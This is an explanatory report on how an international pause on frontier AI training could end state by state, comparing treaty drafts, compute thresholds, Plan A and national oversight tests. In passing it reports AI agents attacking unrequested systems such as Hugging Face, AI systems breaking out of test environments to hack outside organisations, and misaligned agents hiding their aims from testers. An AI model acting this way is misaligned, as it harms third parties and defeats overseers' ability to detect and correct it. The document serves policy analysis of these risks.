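# Country-by-country qualification to resume frontier AI training

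## What it means for one country to qualify

Country-by-country qualification is one possible way to end an international pause on the largest AI training runs. Each state would stay under the pause until a review found that its laws, its protection of AI systems and its openness to inspectors were good enough. It could then resume training within stated limits, whether or not other states had done so. As of December 2026, no such pause is in force, no body exists to grant permission to resume, and the procedure is still a question of design.

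Governments already use roughly similar procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, looks at a state's nuclear activities as a whole and reports whether all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The European Union admits new members one by one and ties each step to reforms it has assessed. Neither deals with anything much like AI, but together they provide most of the evidence on how reviews of entire countries work and fail.

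### Training runs and compute thresholds

A large AI model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a computer feeds the network text or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time.

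Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip 32 years. Ten thousand of them, working at half their top speed, would finish it in a little over two days.

A compute threshold is a limit on the FLOP used in a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement based on such limits. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what the finished system can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a rule that applies only once the dangerous model exists comes too late. Anyone can calculate the size of a run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the training time.

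A country is also a practical unit for granting permission to train. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of suppliers. The chips sit on some state's territory, in buildings with heavy power lines, so that state's government can count them and other governments can check the count.

Compute is still an imperfect measure of capability, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the amount needed falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model trained within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now could match one that would need 27 times as much compute today. So the draft also bans research into better training methods, a step Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Without the ban,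 officials would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary computers.

Thresholds on training also do not restrict the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that a halt had to come before anyone trained a system able to automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That point may already have passed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A pause that began now would probably also need rules on running models, which a compute threshold for training does not provide.

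### A pause on paper

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the draft in November 2025. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction, and they want a halt that could last decades. Someone who wanted a two-year pause for other reasons would choose different numbers, and the four expect negotiators to revise the draft's numbers.

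The draft sorts training runs by size. The last column below, calculated from the draft's figures, gives the time each run would take on 16 H100 chips at full speed. Sixteen chips is the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
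| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

The cluster limit and the run limit support each other. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an owner would have to run them continuously for two years to break the main prohibition. The limits protect much less against further training of older models, where the same owner could reach the prohibited level in under three months.

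The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much to train. The paper estimates that between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the limit by the middle of that year. Developers had openly released the weights of many of these models, so nobody could stop people from using them, but a separate limit on further training is meant to keep people from improving them much. A pause on these terms would hold new training runs below the size the industry had already reached. As a precedent, the paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships.

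A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would be in charge. An Executive Council would oversee it, starting with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Before a training run in the monitored band, the state would report the run to the Technical Body and provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Both would have to approve in writing before the run could start, and either could refuse or require changes.

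The Technical Body's powers would continue during training. It could demand copies of the partly trained model. If monitoring turned up worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a halt to that run or to a whole class of runs until it judged them safe. In an emergency, the director-general could also change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the Council's agreement.

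*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a training run go ahead if the agency does not respond to a report within thirty days. The MIRI paper's rule instead treats an unanswered request as refused. The draft treaty's agency, which answers to a fifteen-member council, can give notice that it needs longer as often as it likes, and the state can appeal against excessive delay. Anyone designing a review of whole countries also has to decide whether an unanswered application is approved or refused, with far more at stake in each one.

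The MIRI draft has little detail on how the halt would end. The agreement has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues leave the exit conditions open to debate, and those they suggest mostly concern the world as a whole, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). The articles on training and duration give no state a way to restart ahead of the others. The closest provision is an exemption under which the Technical Body may allow runs above the limit for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but it applies to the activity regardless of the country. Qualification by country would have to be added to an agreement like this one.

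### One state applies

In an invented example with invented numbers, a pause bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a state with two large AI companies wants to resume them. Its application includes its law on AI training, details of its regulator's budget and powers, and a list of every large cluster of chips on its territory. An assessing body spends a year reviewing the application. Its staff visit data centres, interview the regulator's engineers and test the companies' AI safeguards, which are the measures that prevent models and their weights from being stolen, being misused or escaping human control. The body then writes a report.

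A separate deciding body reads the report and grants the qualification. The state's companies may now train models using up to 10²⁶ FLOP, at three named sites, for two years, with inspectors on the premises. In the second year the inspectors learn of a large unreported run at a fourth site. The deciding body suspends the permission, and training stops while the state explains the run. If a company hid the run and the regulator then shut it down, the state may get its permission back within months. If officials knew, the deciding body revokes the qualification, and the state has to apply again.

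Under country-by-country qualification, permission to train belongs to the state, although companies do the training. The MIRI draft already assigns responsibility this way, with each party undertaking not to carry out oversized runs or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. One drawback is that a company in a state that has not qualified cannot resume training, however good its own practices. Another is that a careless company in a qualified state may train, and everyone else depends on that state's regulator to catch it.

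The reviewers examined only national conditions, which are facts about one state's laws, institutions and openness to inspection. Some of the danger in frontier training doesn't depend on which state does it. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable system under control, a well-run country with excellent inspectors doesn't know either. A requirement such as knowing how to control these systems is a shared condition, which must be met before anyone resumes training.

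### Where things stand in December 2026

Many people who build these systems now want a way to slow down, but almost no government has offered to stop. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not demand a pause or propose a threshold. Their reasoning bears on country-by-country restarts because they say that competition presses each company and each country not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, a signatory who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence,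 added that the effort works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Amodei's September essay went further than the statement. He gave two reasons for slowing: the speed-up from AI building AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that democratic governments and companies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the United States and other democracies then seek coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

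Within the month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which the press likened to a nuclear hotline. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would be in November but gave no date for the channel to open. Neither government's statement on AI mentions inspections or limits on training. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical six-stage path towards their agreement, in which secure channels between American and Chinese officials belong to the second stage and negotiation over a ban on large training runs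 begins in the third.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The pact fills one page and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The pact also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The accord would count for little as evidence of domestic oversight in a qualification assessment, because it consists of companies' promises about their own conduct and Basu describes no official with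 the power to stop a training run.

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without human control), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He runs a company that depends on training models, so readers may discount his view, but many people without that stake share his worry about rivals.

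Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that an American pause on its own would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pact without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose binding every state and verifying compliance, but concede that the political will for this does not exist. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether Washington and Beijing could check on each other well enough to trust a halt. Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he warns that compliance is hard to verify.

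UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for something broader. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot impose one and would need the support of the United States. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the US delegation's message to an international summit in Delhi in February as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

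## Choosing between restarting by country and restarting together

A review of one state tests its national conditions, such as the quality of its regulator. A pause that ends country by country also needs shared conditions, which must hold before anyone restarts. These are easy to overlook because almost every safety topic has a national part that can be mistaken for the whole. For theft of a model's weights, for example, the shared condition is that some known defence would stop a foreign intelligence service, and the national condition is that a country's data centres have installed that defence. The pairs below are invented examples.

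| Topic | Shared condition | National condition |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI systems | Researchers have methods that reliably keep systems of this capability doing what people intend | The regulator checks that companies use the methods and can stop a run if they don't |
| Theft of weights | A known defence holds against a well-funded intelligence service | Every data centre that does frontier training has installed it |
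| Misuse | Developers can build models that refuse dangerous requests under sustained attack | The law makes companies show this before they release a model |
| Undeclared training | Inspectors have tools that can detect a large hidden run | The state lets them use the tools anywhere on its territory |

### If a pause tested only the national column

In a hypothetical case, the first state to apply is small and rich, with a strict law, honest inspectors and well-guarded data centres, and it qualifies. A company there then trains a system much more capable than any before it and runs every test the law requires, and the regulator reviews and approves the results. If the tests can't detect the system's worst faults, these safeguards won't prevent the harm, which could spread to other countries.

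Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks it quite plausible that tests would miss such faults. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that very capable agents whose aims had gone wrong might realise this and conceal it until they no longer needed to. Developers would then have no quick way to find out what to fix. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives a more ordinary reason that tests could miss faults. Aviation regulators can calculate risk from decades of crashes and known faults, but evaluations of AI models test for dangers that someone has already thought of.

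Some evidence suggests that good intentions and money aren't enough. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked outside organisations, as the host of a Lawfare podcast recounted in August. Both companies have large safety teams. But stricter national rules on test environments might have prevented the breakouts, so the incidents don't prove that the systems were impossible to contain.

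Someone also has to decide when a shared condition holds, which is harder than inspecting a regulator. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) suggests that the states in a pause could appoint a council of AI safety experts, and considers two tasks for it. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over about the next 25 years, with and without the limits. But some governments may worry most about mass unemployment and others about systems that escape control, and they may not want to join an agreement that lets experts overrule them. The council could instead check whether a list of research problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, has been solved.

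One candidate for such a list is resistance to misuse. Zou and colleagues (2025), whose work Finke describes, gave testers strong incentives to make a model produce harmful output on ten test cases. In 3,000 hours of combined testing, many testers succeeded on some cases, but none succeeded on all ten. In a challenge open to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, which would have proved wrong any council that had certified the model after the first round. Finke sketches other candidates, including mathematical proofs that a system meets its safety requirements, but recommends none of them and considers none sufficient alone.

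A council also can't answer the question once and for all. Kokotajlo expects developers will have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps start some training runs over with a different design. A sensible shared condition would cover systems up to a stated level of capability, and the council would have to meet again before anyone went further.

### Finke's plan for ending a pause

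Finke's own proposal relaxes the limits for all signatories at once. It assumes that the NATO members and China have signed a compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft, and that a few states outside the agreement could still build advanced AI. It also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, and that governments therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke looked at eight other agreements to see how one like this might end. Four concern nuclear weapons or defences against them: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention limit other arms. The last two protect the environment: the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its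 Montreal Protocol.

None of these treaties sets criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty. The lack of ending criteria makes sense for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe to build, but it leaves the designers of a temporary pause with little to copy.

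Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit against four standards. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the risks have really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it only on paper. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. It has precedent if something similar has worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments in such an agreement would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The grades are Finke's own judgements.

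| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
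| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it scores lower on verifiability, as the problems with the ten test cases would suggest.

The table doesn't include qualification by country. The closest entry is a suggestion, under preparedness, that each signatory submit a report on its plans for advanced AI. By Finke's standards, qualification would probably do poorly on accuracy if used alone, since a state's institutions are weak evidence of whether anyone can control the technology. It would do better on precedent, because the IAEA and the EU already review whole countries. It could do well or poorly on sovereignty, since a state could resume training before every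 other state is ready but would have to accept inspections and a verdict from outsiders.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The signatories would set up a new organisation and give it five years to propose conditions, which must address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories can't agree on conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke models the plan on the Vienna Convention, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Unlike the convention, the plan would impose restrictions from the first day.

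Postponement is reasonable when nobody knows what the right conditions are, but it gives impatient governments a good deal of power. Under Finke's wording, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wants to resume training could reject whatever conditions the organisation proposes and then reject the extension, which would end the pause for everyone before the shared condition was met. Finke offers a variation that requires the consent of only a chosen subset of signatories. This would prevent a state outside the subset from blocking an extension, but the United States and China would surely both be in the subset and could still block one.

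Any signatory could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead. If no outside state could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out.

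The same clause would cause problems for country-by-country qualification. If a review takes a year, as in the hypothetical application described earlier, and leaving takes four months, the state most impatient to train could resume sooner by leaving, without passing any test. It would have to cite an extraordinary event, and other states might reject its justification, as many reject North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the NPT.

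### Letting one state go first

Restarting by country gives each government a reason to reform. If a legislature funds a good regulator and lets foreign inspectors in, its companies can resume training on a date that depends largely on its own work. If everyone has to wait for the last state, the same legislature may sensibly put off the expense. However, few countries have a company that could train a frontier model, so the reward means little to most of the world. Those countries' cooperation would still matter, for instance in tracing chips, and a pause agreement would have to offer them something else, such as access to other countries' models.

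Restarting by country also means that no state has to wait for the slowest one, or for one that prefers the pause to continue. Finke points out that if the agreement could end only once a particular state had joined a single global AI project, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out. This is an argument only against a collective restart that requires unanimity, though. A rule could instead let a group of leading states act for the rest.

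The states still waiting would feel pressure to catch up, since they would fall further behind with every month a rival trained. But the same pressure may lead a government to leave the agreement or train without declaring it, and both options look better the more it has lost by waiting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat reassuring, since it has about 190 parties and only North Korea has used its withdrawal clause. However, a government that failed its AI review would be watching a rival do what it had given up itself, and most parties to the treaty weren't in that position.

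The main objection to restarting by country is that AI risk crosses borders. A system trained in a qualified state could escape or be stolen, and harm people in countries that had no part in the decision. Neither restarting by country nor restarting together is safe unless the shared condition holds. If it does, the objection is much weaker, because the remaining danger depends mostly on how well the state supervises its companies, which reviewers have examined. A collective restart with no national conditions would be worse, because it would let badly supervised companies start on the same day as well supervised ones.

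The harder problem is the head start. In the invented example, a qualified state may train with 10²⁶ FLOP while the others stay at 10²⁴. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a state under the lower limit would need a little over four years to match what the qualified state could train on its first day. The wait would be longer if the pause also banned research into better methods, as the MIRI draft does. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so even a short delay between the two countries' approvals would change their relative positions a lot.

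Some analysts doubt that a lead of this kind would be decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that AI has no clear finish line, that competitors can and will replicate advances, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. This would be reassuring if AI improved at a steady rate, but the people who worry most about head starts expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement, so that a few months' lead becomes decisive. Much of the dispute about restarting by country depends on which view is right. Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer of 2026, driven by AI that helps to build AI, counts in favour of the second view but falls well short of showing that a small lead would become permanent. Giving qualified states small permissions at first and enlarging them in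 stages would shrink the head start in either case.

A country that failed to qualify might also doubt that the test was fair. Dave Friedman, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China can direct firms and build infrastructure quickly but is much less suited to independent auditing and to truthful disclosure about anything military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and less power to command its companies. A test that gave most weight to independent auditors would therefore tend to pass the United States first, and one that stressed control over companies would tend to pass China first. The other country would have grounds for calling the test rigged, even if its designers had acted in good faith.

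### Plan A, a limit that two governments raise together

The most detailed plan for restarting together is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In it, Kokotajlo and five co-authors describe a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. They recommend this path, which they call Plan A, but give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

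Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A, at its most basic, an arms control deal. Each government limits its own companies so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners and racing ahead. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the central mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies in both countries keep training models under a ceiling on capability, in data centres the other side can audit. Both governments raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

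All countries share the ceiling, which changes over time. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. Those companies would publish their AI research so that foreign governments and independent scientists could see what they were doing and object. A weak regulator would therefore be discovered while its companies were training, whereas qualification by country would make those companies wait until the regulator had improved.

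Alexander says the other countries would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", following the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. He thinks their consent isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Friedman disagrees, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage over the chip industry. He expects them to bargain hard for exemptions and security guarantees.

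Plan A argues that AI should advance as fast as it safely can, partly because agreements can't be trusted to last, so Axios' *First look* (2026) was slightly misleading when it summarised the message as "slow everything down". Alexander mentions the New START arms treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his account barely lasted two years. He also assumes that each side would hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and reports a calculation that a secret project on that scale would take more than a decade to become decisive. If he is right about any of this, a qualification process that keeps most countries waiting for fifteen years is dangerous, however careful its reviews.

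### Who keeps the lead

Plan A would give up much of the United States' current lead in AI. According to Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent, China has 20 percent, and the rest of the world has 45 percent. The American advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and published research also lets Chinese companies catch up on algorithms. Davidson worries that China would be much better placed to win if the deal then collapsed, but he still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

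Plan A has a way to undo this. American data centres would stand in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, so each side could destroy the other's data centres if it caught the other cheating. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Without the threat, the computing power built up under the deal would make a later race much faster. He estimates from the scenario's figures that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 than it would have without the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. Qualification by country could create a milder form of the same hazard, since every state that passed would accumulate chips and trained staff that it could use if the agreement failed. Davidson would rather stop the growth in hardware and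 let software improve slowly.

Friedman thinks the United States and China would not agree to the bargain, because China would want access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Several commentators quoted in Zvi (2026), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, say much the same, and one suggests that China might accept equality but never a treaty that made American superiority permanent. Zvi concedes that a deal both sides could accept will be hard to find, but adds that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed.

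Published American positions support Friedman's view. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 describes what would keep America ahead and credits chip export controls with holding Chinese laboratories back. Anthropic's chief executive wants to pace the frontier, but the company also wants to keep the lead while doing so. Kokotajlo doesn't consider export controls essential and would accept either enforcing or repealing them. He has also changed his mind about the order of events, telling Lawfare in August 2026 that serious American regulation should probably come first, because China is more likely to join once the United States has a working version at home. If so, a government would be building the institutions covered by a qualification review before any treaty required them.

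China's interest in the deal is also uncertain. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* weighs an American lead of about eight months in AI models against a Chinese lead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other things, and questions why a confident, rising power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of the scenario's writers replied in the comments that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would be easier to win support for a deal in Washington, but not in Beijing.

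The same essay criticises the scenario for lacking rules to settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. In general, the scenario's authors expect a practice to stop when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The essay's author replies that governments sign treaties to avoid settling things by clout. The scenario's authors invite anyone with a better procedure to propose it, and maintain that even a loose arrangement with open research is better than a secret race. They are probably right about that, but a government deciding whether to put its data centres within a rival's reach would want more. Qualification by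 country has an advantage here, because a review against written tests leaves less for leaders to negotiate.

Other critics think that nobody should restart in the foreseeable future. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi quotes, admires the scenario but expects humans and AI systems working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks an attempt at Plan A might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. His view amounts to doubting that the shared condition can be met with anything like current methods. If he is right, meeting every national condition would not justify restarting.

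### A joint ceiling with national entry

Negotiators could combine the two approaches. The leading powers would set a ceiling on training for everyone and raise it only when the evidence on control justified it, and national reviews would determine which states could train up to it. A state that qualified late would join at the current ceiling, which would limit the lead of the first to qualify. Publishing research, as Plan A requires, would narrow the gap further, but it would also give secret projects the same information.

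Country-by-country qualification would suit most countries better than it would suit the United States and China. If one of the two passed its review and the other failed, the one that failed would have little reason to let its main rival resume training. It could probably block the permission, since both countries would expect a veto, as they have in the MIRI draft. A middle-sized country could well be approved on its own timetable, but the United States and China would most likely restart together or not at all.

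## Writing the tests a country must pass

Reviewers can't do much with an instruction that a country's oversight, AI safeguards and openness to inspectors should be "good enough". Someone has to define these standards before the first country applies, or the assessing body will end up inventing them partway through a powerful country's application. The tests also have to cover whether a country can enforce its laws, because a parliament can copy another country's AI law in a few months, but it takes years to build a regulator whose engineers can tell when a company is breaking it.

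### A certificate for whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a worked-out scheme. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, while national regulators dealt with the companies. To be certified, a state would have to put the international standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

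The scheme does not need a pause. An uncertified state could go on training, but certified states would refuse to import its AI products, or any goods made with its AI, and could refuse to sell it chips. Trager and colleagues would also consider making these trade bans a condition of certification. If a state then lost its certificate, its trading partners' laws would already close their markets to it, and any government that wanted to spare it would have to change the rules. Under most international agreements, governments must instead take action to punish a state. However, governments would find this version harder to agree on, and the departure of one big market could lead others to drop out.

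Aviation already works a little like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can keep out the airlines of countries that don't. AI models will be harder to keep out than airliners because customers can reach them over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that governments struggle to control software and think export controls would have to develop further.

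The scheme leaves companies to national regulators partly to protect secrets. International staff who scrutinised the most advanced developers closely enough to judge their safety would learn how to build the same systems, and the knowledge could spread. Small states that lack the engineers to monitor their own companies could ask the international body to do it. Relying on national regulators is sensible for ordinary safety rules but poorly suited to a pause, because each government would have to trust a rival's regulator about the very thing it most fears the rival is hiding. The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Under a pause, a defence ministry could do the forbidden training run itself, so a qualification test has to cover the state's own computers too.

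Trager and colleagues leave most of the standards open but sketch a licensing system that a state might have to adopt. A developer would need a licence for itself and another for each large model, and would tell the regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware. Large data centres would also need licences and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. As examples, they suggest thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for a model licence, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether, and 1,000 chips for a data centre licence. A thousand H100s at full speed would finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about twelve days, so an unlicensed site just under the chip limit could break a pause within two weeks. A pause would need a data centre threshold closer to MIRI's sixteen chips.

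*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a simpler penalty. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Chips are easier to control than products. Many steps in their supply chain depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Unlike a ban on products, a chip ban also takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model.

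However, the threat is weakest against the countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips, and the US government already decides which countries may buy them. China makes some of its own. The ban also wouldn't affect chips that a country had already installed. But a middle-sized country hoping to qualify would have a lot to lose, so Belfield's idea would give it a reason to keep its regulator working after the review.

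Neither proposal gives much detail about what would convince a reviewer that a state enforces its rules. Trager and colleagues point to a useful model, the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering. Its reviewers check a country's laws and, separately, whether its system achieves eleven defined outcomes, so a country with excellent laws can still get a bad report. The tests below are an invented example that follows this pattern and borrows parts from published proposals.

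### Domestic oversight

A country would pass this test if its regulator was told about every frontier training run before it began and could stop any run the same day, even if the company or the minister objected.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, describes one form of the power to stop a training run. A senior official could order a developer to halt development, internal use or release. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That standard is reasonable for ordinary regulation, but a pause needs a lower one, because a run above the compute threshold would be unlawful whether or not anyone could show that it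 was about to cause harm.

The best evidence that a regulator can halt a training run would be a drill in which the reviewers pick a run, ask the regulator to halt it, and time how long the chips take to stop. The reviewers would probably learn more from this than from studying the statute. They might find, for example, that the order needs a signature from a ministry that has invested in the company, or that the power covers only the sale of a model, so the developer can keep training it and using it in-house.

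To assess licensing, reviewers would read the regulator's files and look for applications that it refused, sent back or approved with conditions. If a regulator has approved everything, the companies may be unusually careful, but the regulator may also be approving applications without scrutinizing them. The files should also show engineers asking questions that companies found awkward to answer.

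Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a low number can mean that companies are safe or that they aren't reporting incidents. Reviewers could sample the companies' internal incident logs and count how many of the serious entries reached the regulator, and how quickly. They would also want to see legal protection for whistleblowers, which ARI includes, and to talk to some employees without a manager present.

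Tests of a regulator's staff and independence depend mainly on facts about pay, budgets and careers. The regulator needs people who can read training code, and they will be expensive because AI companies want them too. ARI would give the US regulator special hiring and pay powers, station a permanent team of examiners at the developers, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks, and restrict staff moves between the regulator and the developers. Reviewers could ask where the last ten engineers to leave the regulator went. They should also ask who can dismiss the regulator's head, because a government racing for AI leadership may want a training run to continue as much as the company does.

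A country review would need ARI's distinction between compliance and adequacy throughout. A developer complies if it does what its published safety plan promises, and the plan is adequate if keeping those promises would be enough. A regulator that checks only compliance will pass a company that follows an inadequate plan. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms check compliance, but would permanently keep judgements of adequacy with the government.

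### AI safeguards

The safeguards test covers what happens inside the companies. Its three parts deal with theft, testing and outside review, and for each it is easy to produce documents without putting the safeguards into practice.

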